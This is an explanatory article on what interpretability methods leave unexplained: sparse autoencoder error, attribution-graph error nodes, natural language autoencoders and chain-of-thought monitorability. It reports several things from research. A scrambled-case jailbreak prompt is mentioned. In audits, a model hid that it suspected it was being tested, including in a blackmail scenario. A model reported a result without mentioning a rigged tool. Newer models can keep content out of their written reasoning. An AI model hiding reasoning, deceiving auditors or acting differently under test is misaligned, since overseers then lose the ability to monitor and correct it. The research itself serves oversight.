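Qwen's SAEs had the lowest FVU of the nine models with complete results, and Gemma-2-9B's had the highest. But Qwen's had the highest FVU outside the dominant direction, and they increased loss more than Gemma's did, even though Gemma's overall FVU was 180 times as high. FVU outside the dominant direction doesn't reliably predict the increase in loss across models either. Pythia-70M had the lowest FVU by that measure and the largest increase in loss in the table.

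The dominant direction still matters to the model. Delisle and Tan took 141 features in Qwen that aligned with it more than most and removed only their contribution along it. The loss rose by 6.1, compared with 0.7 when they removed only the same features' contribution in other directions. But rebuilding the direction takes only one number per activation, so an SAE's success at this is little evidence of how well it captures the many other things the model represents.

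The direction also distorts rankings of which features matter most. An SAE can rebuild (2, 0) with one feature that points along it, or with a pair whose second numbers cancel, such as (1, 1) and (1, −1) or (1, 3) and (1, −3). Different training runs can therefore learn different combinations. Removing just one feature of a pair breaks the cancellation and does a lot of damage, which makes that feature look important. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 features ranked most important had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

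To fix both problems, Delisle and Tan removed the direction from the activations, trained the SAE on what was left, and added the direction back to the reconstruction. In GPT-2, this raised the share of the 50 most important features that had a match in another run from 5.5% to 73%. In Qwen, the FVU outside the direction fell from 33.0% to 21.8%. In the other models, the error fell by only 0.8% to 4.9% of its original value.

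The size of this effect varies among published SAEs. FVU outside the direction was typically 2.1 times the total FVU for Google's Gemma Scope 2 and 99 times for Qwen Scope. The two were almost equal for OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, which rescale every activation to the same length first. Qwen Scope's developers had excluded extreme activations during training. When Delisle and Tan also excluded about 0.8% of activations from the test, its ratio fell from 99 to about 1.03. An FVU is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tokens were included and whether the activations were rescaled.

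### What the error contains

Researchers call the part of the internal state that SAEs miss "dark matter". *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) investigates whether the dark matter in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B consists of ordinary features that a larger dictionary would find.

They predicted the error vector from the activation using a linear map, which can only multiply the activation's numbers by fixed weights and add them up. In the loan example, the dictionary has no feature for the third number, so the error always equals the third number. A linear map that copies the third number predicts this error perfectly. An error that a linear map can predict may therefore come from directions that the SAE hasn't learned. They call the predictable part linear error and the remainder nonlinear error.

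The linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error vectors, depending on the SAE. The linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, but in the middle layers the nonlinear error stayed about the same size when the number of active features per token was fixed. If this trend continues, enlarging the dictionary will eventually stop reducing the error. Gao and colleagues had found a similar limit. When they fitted curves to the error of SAEs of different sizes, curves that leveled off above zero fitted much better.

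The trend is an extrapolation, and it was weaker elsewhere in the network, where the nonlinear error in some layers also fell as dictionaries grew. Allowing more features to be active at once reduced this error too, but it makes each activation harder to interpret.

Engels and colleagues then trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one Gemma SAE. The SAE for the linear part had an FVU of about 0.54, compared with 0.59 for the nonlinear part, and its features were about five percentage points easier to describe in words. These differences fit the idea that the linear part contains more undiscovered features, but they are small, and both new SAEs left more than half of the variance unexplained.

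The encoder could cause part of the nonlinear error by picking the wrong features from a good dictionary. Researchers tested this by keeping the dictionary and choosing the active features with a slower, more careful method. Total FVU fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed, so the encoder's bad choices explain little of it.

Training an SAE on a narrower set of inputs can also reduce the error. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers and compared them with the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs. The medical SAEs explained roughly 15% to 20% more of the variance, and their remaining error was more purely nonlinear. We would expect this if general-purpose dictionaries lack room for specialized medical features. However, the medical texts also shared a format, which made them easier to reconstruct than varied text. A bank could likewise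 train an SAE only on loan applications, but it would have no reason to expect the same accuracy on other kinds of input.

### Does the error affect behavior?

Engels and colleagues tested whether later layers use the error or whether it is noise. They added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the increase in loss disappeared. Each part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size, with the linear part perhaps helping slightly more. The nonlinear error is therefore hard to dismiss as noise, even though it is harder to describe with features than the linear error.

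SAE errors raise the loss more than random changes of the same length, which earlier work took as a sign that the errors were unusually harmful. According to Engels and colleagues, two follow-up studies found no such difference when the random changes pointed from one real activation towards another. Changes in most random directions have little effect on a model's output, so the earlier work probably used too weak a baseline.

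Delisle and Tan's later results also suggest that the error contains information the model uses. Their improved SAE for Qwen cut the error outside the dominant direction by 34% and the increase in loss by 44%. Some of the improvement in loss may come from restoring the dominant direction exactly rather than from the other information the new SAE captured.

A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the features can predict what the model will do when someone changes several of them together. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at the same point in Gemma-3 1B on three behaviors, including the IOI task. Prompts with a lower FVU did not have fewer cases where the predicted effect of a change had the wrong sign (correlations of −0.11 to −0.01). A score that directly measured how well the features' effects combine had correlations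 of 0.27 to 0.43 with the frequency of these errors. Six SAEs in one small model are limited evidence, but someone who wants to steer a model with its features should test combinations of them instead of relying on FVU.

### Attribution graphs and error nodes

An SAE describes the internal state at one point in the network. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs to follow a computation from the prompt to the output. Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs to find the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

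"Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models" replaces SAEs with transcoders, which use sparse features to predict an MLP's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the internal state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The largest version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features in total. When it replaced all of the model's MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on about 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

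Agreement on half the prompts is too low for studying a particular answer. For each prompt, the researchers therefore calculate the transcoder's error at every layer and position and add it back. They also hold the attention patterns and some rescaling factors fixed. The result matches the original model's output exactly, but only because the corrections supply whatever the features missed.

The attribution graph shows these corrections as error nodes, alongside nodes for the tokens in the prompt, the active features and the possible outputs. An edge shows how much one node directly adds to or subtracts from another. An error node can influence other nodes but has no incoming edges, so a researcher who traces an output back to an error node cannot trace it any further.

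Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both are computed from the absolute values of the influences between nodes, rescaled so that each node's inputs add up to 1.

- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that we can trace all the way back to the prompt through features alone.
- The graph completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from features or prompt tokens instead of error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.

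For one representative prompt, the graph from the 10-million-feature cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and a graph completeness score of 0.80. The replacement score is lower because gaps compound along a path. Suppose an output gets 80% of its input from a feature and 20% from an error node, and that feature gets 80% of its input from the prompt and 20% from another error node. Each node is 80% accounted for, so graph completeness is 0.80. But only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt, so the replacement score is 0.64. With four such steps, it would be 0.41.

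This also explains why graphs from ordinary transcoders, which cover one layer each, had a replacement score of only 0.37 on the same prompt despite a graph completeness of 0.78. On a different prompt, the average path was 3.7 steps long with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 steps with the cross-layer version. Raising each graph completeness score to the power of the corresponding path length gives 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 and 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60, close to the replacement scores.

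Shorter paths can misrepresent how the model works. On a prompt about Copenhagen, the per-layer version showed a chain of seven steps in which Copenhagen features activated more Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues note that if the original model takes those steps, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism, even though it has the higher replacement score.

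The graphs that people read leave out more. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. The default settings reduced it to 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, and a graph with 27 nodes had 0.58. Researchers then combine similar features by hand into an even simpler diagram. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these diagrams because they often omit necessary but uninteresting parts. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) applies versions of both scores to simplified diagrams, counting only influence that passes through the grouped features.

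Neither score covers the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended. The graph showed that information came from the position of option B, but not why the model attended to that option. The graph therefore does not explain how the model selected the correct answer, and this gap does not appear as an error node.

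A graph can also be wrong about the parts it includes, so the researchers changed features and compared the effects in the original model with those in the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences grew over further layers, so the graphs are more reliable for short steps than for long chains.

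### When error nodes hide the origin of a refusal

The average scores can hide prompts on which the method fails. Ameisen and colleagues describe one such prompt, a request for an office macro that searches for passwords. The request used scrambled letters and mixed upper and lower case to get past the model's safeguards, but the model refused it.

The graph contained features related to refusal at the point where the model's reply begins. When the researchers tried to trace those features back to the prompt, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Something in those words led the model to refuse, but the graph couldn't show what it was.

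The researchers were not surprised, because the transcoder had learned its features from more ordinary text. But people who want to get past safeguards often write unusual prompts on purpose, so an auditor who relies on scores from ordinary text could easily overestimate how much the features explain in such cases. It is safer to calculate the scores for the prompt in question.

Error nodes might also help detect mistakes in a model's reasoning. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses their influence as one input to a classifier for such mistakes. But the classifier also uses many other properties of the graph, so this doesn't show that error nodes can identify mistakes on their own.

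### A feature's label and what it does

An English explanation based on features could be wrong even with no error. FVU and the graph scores use each feature's exact strength, as the encoder calculates it, and would stay the same if someone shuffled all the labels, but a person reading the explanation depends on those labels. If the feature labeled "heavy debts" in the bank's model responds only to credit card debt, the reader will mispredict its effect on applicants with large student loans.

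Ameisen and colleagues say their labels are typically much too coarse to describe exactly when a feature is active. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during". A feature that meant "say 'during'" should have been active on all twelve, but no feature was. Each was active in only some of the contexts where "during" comes next, and features became more specific as the transcoder grew. A larger dictionary can therefore reduce the error but make accurate labels harder to write.

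The way researchers score labels can hide that a label is too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores well on a test that mostly measures recall, the share of active cases that the label covers. It would score badly on a test that also measured precision, the share of cases covered by the label where the feature is active, because the feature is inactive for many uses of "stop". A label needs both high recall and high precision.

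Delisle and Tan had one language model write a label for each feature and another use the label to predict where the feature would be active. For the 100 most important features in the standard SAE for Pythia-1.4B, the labels scored 0.55 or 0.67, depending on which model wrote them, where 0.5 is chance. When they handled the dominant direction separately, the scores rose to 0.73 and 0.74. Some of the features ranked most important in the standard SAE therefore had labels that predicted their activity little better than chance.

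Arithmetic shows how easily people mislabel features, because researchers can test every sum in a given range. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and saw exactly when each feature was active. When they had looked only at ordinary text examples, they thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5. It represented adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, whereas the mistaken label would also cover 7 + 8. Nobody can list every harmful request, so a similar mistake about a refusal feature would be much harder to find.

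## How much is lost when the explanation is written in English?

People have to label an SAE's features after training, and a label can be wrong even when the reconstruction is good. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead turns an activation into an English description and then rebuilds the activation from that description, so the reconstruction depends on the same text that people read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and used it to audit Claude models before release (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

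### Training one model to describe and another to rebuild

An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation at the point where a word would normally enter the network, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and must output the original activation.

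Plain copies of the model write nonsense at first, because they have never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore gave both models a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and summarized what a language model would need to consider to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to output the activations from the summaries. Each step of the main training then works as follows:

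1. The verbalizer writes descriptions of a batch of activations.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds an activation from each description.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kinds of description that led to close reconstructions.
4. Ordinary supervised training moves the reconstructor's outputs closer to the original activations.

Training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are readable English. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. A penalty for drifting from the warm-start style helps prevent this. To check for a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the points in the descriptions, paraphrased the text and translated it into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor relies mostly on what the descriptions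 mean.

### What the score leaves out

As with SAEs, the score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is one minus the ratio of squared reconstruction error to total variance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after the main training. The FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling added about the same amount.

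The missing 0.2 to 0.4 could have several causes. The verbalizer may omit something that it could have described, or the reconstructor may fail to use something in the text. The description may also be too coarse. "Heavy debts" covers debts of 45% and 90% of income, and no reconstructor can tell from those words which one the activation represents. Its best guess is the average of all the activations that share the description, so the best possible score for a set of descriptions is:

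best FVE = 1 − average variance among activations with the same description / total variance

The model may be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger for some behavior, which the model might be unable to name even though other techniques can detect it. They call this concern speculative, and the FVE can't show how much of the gap comes from such information.

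An FVE of 0.8 also doesn't mean that the descriptions account for 80% of decisions. Suppose the bank's model is a neural network, and 80% of the variance in its activations comes from loan type and 20% from job tenure, which is unrelated to loan type. Descriptions that capture loan type perfectly but never mention job tenure have an FVE of 0.8. If the model ignores job tenure, the descriptions leave out nothing that affects its decisions. But if it refuses the 1,000 applicants with the shortest tenure, a reader of the descriptions can do no better than predict approval for everyone, and gets every refusal wrong.

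Part of the score may come from repeating text that the model has just read. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) trained a reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64 on Qwen3-8B. One of the paper's NLAs, which read 12 activations at a time and often quoted the text, reached about 0.8. If the baseline is the 12-token reconstructor instead of the average activation, that NLA closes only (0.80 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or about 44%, of the gap between the baseline and a perfect reconstruction.

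### Editing the description to change the output

A more direct way to test a description is to change it and see whether the model's behavior changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested the model had chosen the rhyme in advance.

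The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description. They rebuilt one activation from the original description and one from the edited version, subtracted the first from the second, and added the difference to the model's real activation at the line break. When they made this change strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

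Using the difference between two reconstructions leaves whatever both miss in the model's real activation, so the experiment doesn't test whether the description is enough on its own, which matters for the residual. When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement did work on Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

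The word "mouse" appeared in the edited text, so the change might just have made the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers earned a penalty instead of a reward, and applied the difference at one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. However, the original behavior was sensitive to small details of the setup, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

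### False details in descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model was reading. For example, the description of a text about Korean historical records named a source, "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text didn't mention. Like this one, most false claims are at least related to the subject. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across several neighboring tokens were more likely to be true than those that appeared once.

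Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more, on average, than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to identify the false claims in a particular description. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the FVE rose.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models and found that false claims and bad writing increased during ordinary training. They trace part of the problem to scoring each description by a single activation rebuilt from it. Suppose one description fits activations of −1 and +1 equally well, while another fits a bell curve around 0 with a variance of 1. The best single guess is 0 for both and has the same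 average squared error, so the score can't distinguish them. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit a description. It slowed the growth of false claims while keeping the gains in useful information.

Bazzani and Mossing instead had another language model reward true claims and penalize false ones. Doing this only in the last 50 training steps made claims about the text much more accurate. Doing it throughout training also made false claims rarer, but largely because the descriptions became vague. A description such as "an academic event involving language" is hard to get wrong but gives an auditor very little information.

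### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's researchers use NLA descriptions to form hypotheses, which they then check in other ways. One investigation began when early versions of Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in other languages. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the language of the answer well before the model used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

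In another case, the researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch rather than planned to deceive.

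The audit also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but did not write this in its reasoning. Such suspicion matters because a model that recognizes a safety test may behave differently in real use. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, the model did not blackmail him and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

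Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measures how common this was by having another model read the NLA descriptions of 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses. A response counted if any of the 50 descriptions indicated that the model suspected a test. The model showed signs of suspicion in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. Ten of the 16 tests had rates above 5%, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

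These percentages depend on how many tokens are checked per response. If 0.5% of descriptions mentioned a test at random, checking 50 tokens would flag about 22% of responses. The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that random mentions are much rarer than 0.5%. Sampling can also miss real cases. In the blackmail test, the model wrote down its suspicions more often than the NLA measure detected them, because the 50 tokens rarely came from the relevant part of a long response.

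Nobody can observe directly whether the model suspects a test, so the researchers checked whether the NLA measure moved as expected when they changed the circumstances:

- It was higher on most tests than in real use.
- It rose on six tests when they pushed the model's activations towards those from a prompt stating that it was being tested, and fell when they pushed the other way.
- It stayed the same or fell on 11 tests when they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

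The agreement among these checks is good evidence that the descriptions track something related to tests. It doesn't establish that the model suspects a test on 26% of SWE-bench problems, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures only for comparisons.

Anthropic also tried NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Without access to the model's training data, an AI auditor with an NLA identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. The NLA helped, but most audits still failed. Explanations from NLAs at a later layer included some of the model's odd preferences but not the motive behind them.

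### Does the text explain the activation or only identify it?

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction can't show that a description is true. Their example is a description that combines a list of words the activation responds to, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", with the claim that the model is "deciding to soften bad news". The list may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation. If so, the claim about softening bad news could be false or absent without making the reconstruction worse. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only if the new wording changed the reconstructed activation.

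They apply the same argument to the deletion experiment. Deleting false claims did more damage when the claims were related to the text, which suggests that the score reflects closeness to the right activation rather than truth. The deleted claims were all about the text the model was reading, so the experiment didn't test claims about what the model was doing.

A proof in Denamganaï (2026), *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, supports the objection. Suppose the verbalizer for the bank's model always swaps the words "approve" and "refuse", and the reconstructor swaps them back. Every reconstruction score stays the same, but anyone who believes the descriptions will be wrong about every decision. The warm start makes a complete reversal unlikely in practice. Even so, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that people still judge NLAs mainly by reconstruction,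 although their developers warn that training doesn't force descriptions to be accurate.

The rhyme and reward experiments are better evidence because they test the model's behavior. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model less likely to choose even numbers, as one would expect from the edit. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal connection between the activation and the choice, but they argue that the reconstruction score didn't establish it. They add that the activation might represent the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, rather than a belief about rewards.

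Their first reply is correct, but it supports running interventions rather than rejecting descriptions that pass them. The second matters more when the competing interpretations predict different behavior. In the number experiment they mostly predict the same answers, but for suspicion of tests they could differ. If the activation only records that a prompt looks artificial, the model might also react to an oddly worded request from a real user, and might not react to a realistic test that it had recognized as a test in some other way.

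Šekrst and Geld point out that neither comparing tests with real use nor making prompts more realistic can distinguish between these possibilities. The researchers' direct changes to the activations help a little more, because they came from an explicit statement about testing. But they show that an NLA can detect this signal when researchers add it, not that the signal was already there.

Šekrst and Geld propose reporting claims that identify an activation separately from claims about what it does. An auditor could check a claim of the second kind by editing it and rebuilding the activation. If the rebuilt activation doesn't change, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does change, the auditor can apply the difference to the model and see whether the model's behavior changes in the way the claim implies. They would require this check before auditors treat a claim as a finding. They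 would also report the rate of false claims about the text as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims nobody can check.

### What a reader can learn from the descriptions

Denamganaï tested whether descriptions help a reader to tell true statements from similar false ones. The test used about 95 real chatbot conversations for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a true account and then changed one or two details to produce false rivals. Readers ranked the accounts using an NLA description, the activation itself or the full conversation. Denamganaï scored each reader as follows:

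gain = (reader's score − score with shuffled evidence) / (perfect score − score with shuffled evidence)

This has the same form as a completeness score, with irrelevant evidence as the baseline. For Qwen, readers of the description or the activation gained 58% to 74% when they only had to match an account to its conversation. When the task was to reject false rival accounts of the same conversation, a language model reading the description gained only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. It gained 92% to 100% when it read the conversation instead. The descriptions therefore identify the subject well but lose most of the details that separate a true account from a nearly true one.

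An auditor who has the conversation can look up those details. Descriptions would be more valuable if they revealed something the conversation doesn't, such as why the model gave an answer. Denamganaï put hints in multiple-choice questions and also ran the model without the hints to see which answers depended on them. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer. But the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers could recover little of this information from them. In this case, most of the information was lost in translating the activation into English.

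Bazzani and Mossing found a more encouraging result with Qwen3-8B. They asked it to infer a blogger's age group, the period a book dates from, and an essay author's native language. For nearly every wording of the questions, it answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the original text. The descriptions therefore contained information that the model had but couldn't readily report. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the text alone, which leaves less for an NLA to add on these questions.

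More training did not always make descriptions more useful for auditing. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs for 500 steps each, and every auditing score they tracked improved over the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but descriptions became less likely to mention the historical period or a plausible method for solving a math problem. Scores for detecting the influence of a hint stayed flat. One possible reason is that descriptions have limited space, so details that help the reconstructor replace details that would help an auditor. Anyone training an NLA for audits should therefore use its performance on auditing tasks, not the FVE, to decide when to stop.

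Bazzani and Mossing also cite *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2026), which comes closest to measuring the behavioral residual. It tests whether NLAs and other methods of reading activations help predict whether an edit to a prompt will change the model's behavior. None of the methods improved on predictions made from the conversation alone. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would do in other circumstances. Denamganaï's probe is evidence against this as a general explanation, since it detected such information about hints in two other models.

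### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is also an English explanation of the model's behavior, and its residual is whatever influenced the answer but doesn't appear in the text. Unlike an NLA description, which a separate model writes afterwards, a chain of thought can affect the answer, because the model uses it while producing the rest of its response.

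Written reasoning can still omit important influences. Šekrst and Geld summarize experiments in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short or introduced errors into it, and the final answer often stayed the same. In other experiments, models followed a misleading hint in the prompt without mentioning it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends monitoring the reasoning alongside other safety methods, and warns that the usefulness of this monitoring may be fragile and depend on how developers train their models.

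An auditor can estimate this residual by changing facts in the prompt. Suppose the bank uses a language model that writes a paragraph before each decision and always gives the same decision for the same application. The auditor reruns all 10,000 applications with everyone's job tenure set to the average, and 200 decisions change. If the original paragraphs mentioned job tenure in only 50 of those cases, it influenced the other 150 decisions without being mentioned. The auditor can repeat this for other facts, but will find only the influences they think to test.

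This residual can be larger in newer models, because they can do more without writing anything down. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

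One of AISI's tests measures the hardest math problems a model can solve without written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong contest student an estimated 40 minutes, while the limit for the earlier models AISI tested was about 6 minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

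These tests measure how much reasoning a model can leave unwritten, which may be more than it actually leaves out. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem silently may still write down the steps it uses. But an auditor can no longer assume that it had to write them down to get the answer, so the written reasoning is weaker evidence of how the model reached it.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better text prediction after a model's initial training to a greater ability to reason silently. Some architecture changes also increase this ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what its reasoning contains. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as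 models improve. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with text prediction and asks AI companies to publish both measurements for their models. Developers are unlikely to give up better text prediction to avoid the problem, because it is a central aim of training.

Further training may offset some of this loss. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. The training also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models without this problem. But the reward doesn't guarantee a complete explanation, because reasoning can make an answer easy to predict without including the real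 reason for it.

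## Is the unexplained part noise, or does it follow a pattern?

The residual is 5% whether the 500 decisions that the loan rules miss are spread thinly over all applicants or fall mostly on one kind of applicant. *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations* (2026) calls a residual structured if it has patterns that recur and hold up under reasonable checks, such as failures concentrated in one subgroup, or errors that appear only when the data are kept in time order. Weak errors that don't recur may be noise.

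The bank's model is deterministic, so none of the 500 misses is noise in the sense of being random. The analyst wants to know whether a short description covers many of them or each has its own cause. It helps to test whether the misses are predictable, whether they make the model more accurate, and whether they affect some people more than others.

### Predicting the misses

The analyst labels each of the 10,000 applications as a match or a miss, trains a classifier on some of them to tell the two apart, and scores it on the rest. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen miss above a randomly chosen match. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking has 1. Accuracy is a poor score here because a classifier that never predicts a miss is right 95% of the time. The analyst can shuffle the labels and retrain a few times to see how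 far above 0.5 the AUC can get by chance.

The analyst already knows what the rules predict, so predicting when they will be wrong also predicts the model's decision. If the rules are wrong more than half the time on some type of application, reversing their predictions there shrinks the residual. Reversing them where the rules are wrong 15% of the time would enlarge it, but the pattern is still useful, for example for choosing which cases a person should check.

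A low AUC is only weak evidence of noise. The classifier may not have the relevant fact, such as job tenure, or may be too simple to pick up interactions between facts. It may also need more than 500 misses to learn the pattern. Engels and colleagues' test of SAE errors had a similar limit, since it could detect only the part of the error that a linear map predicts.

### Named attributes and unnamed features

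For a neural network, the analyst can also try to predict the residual from the network's activations. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*, do this for networks that classify images:

1. They take images that people have labeled with attributes, such as "sky" or "bed".
2. They fit a linear formula that predicts the network's answer from the attributes, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.
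3. They keep this formula fixed and add a second one, which uses a few unnamed features. Each unnamed feature is a weighted sum of the activations just before the network's output.

The order of fitting matters because the network computes its answer from those activations. If the researchers fitted both formulas together, the second could reproduce that answer and leave nothing for the attributes to explain. Limiting the number of unnamed features also keeps the second formula small enough to inspect.

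One test used a network that recognizes places in photographs. When the network only had to distinguish indoor from outdoor scenes, a formula based on six attributes (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) matched 95.7% of its answers. When it had to choose among 16 types of scene, the formula matched only 46.2%. The formula reproduced 99% of the network's "home or hotel" answers but none of its answers for seven of the other types.

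Adding eight unnamed features to the attributes raised the match from 46.2% to more than 75%. A linear formula using all the activations reached 78.0%, which was the ceiling. The eight features closed about nine-tenths of the gap between the attributes alone and that ceiling, so most of the residual that this method could reach followed a fairly simple pattern.

The 22% above the ceiling isn't necessarily noise. The network is deterministic, and Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that the share explained can fall when the explanation uses different photographs from those the network was trained on.

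One way to see what an unnamed feature represents is to look at the photographs with its highest and lowest values. With four unnamed features, the photographs at one extreme seemed to show castle-like buildings, and those at another seemed to show people eating. An analyst could label these concepts and add them to the vocabulary. With only one or two features, the photographs had no obvious theme, perhaps because each feature had to combine several concepts.

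The method also exposed a problem in a supposedly interpretable model, which identifies 200 kinds of bird and has to pass its information through 112 named attributes, such as wing color. The true yes/no attributes predicted only 29.4% of its answers, hardly more than the 26.6% for an ordinary network. Adding eight unnamed features raised this to over 80%. This is probably because the model represents each attribute as a continuous number whose exact value carries extra information, so the attribute's name doesn't fully describe what the number contributes.

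Ramaswamy and colleagues warn that someone could misuse their method by calling a model interpretable because its unnamed part has few dimensions. In the bird model, those few dimensions accounted for about half of the answers.

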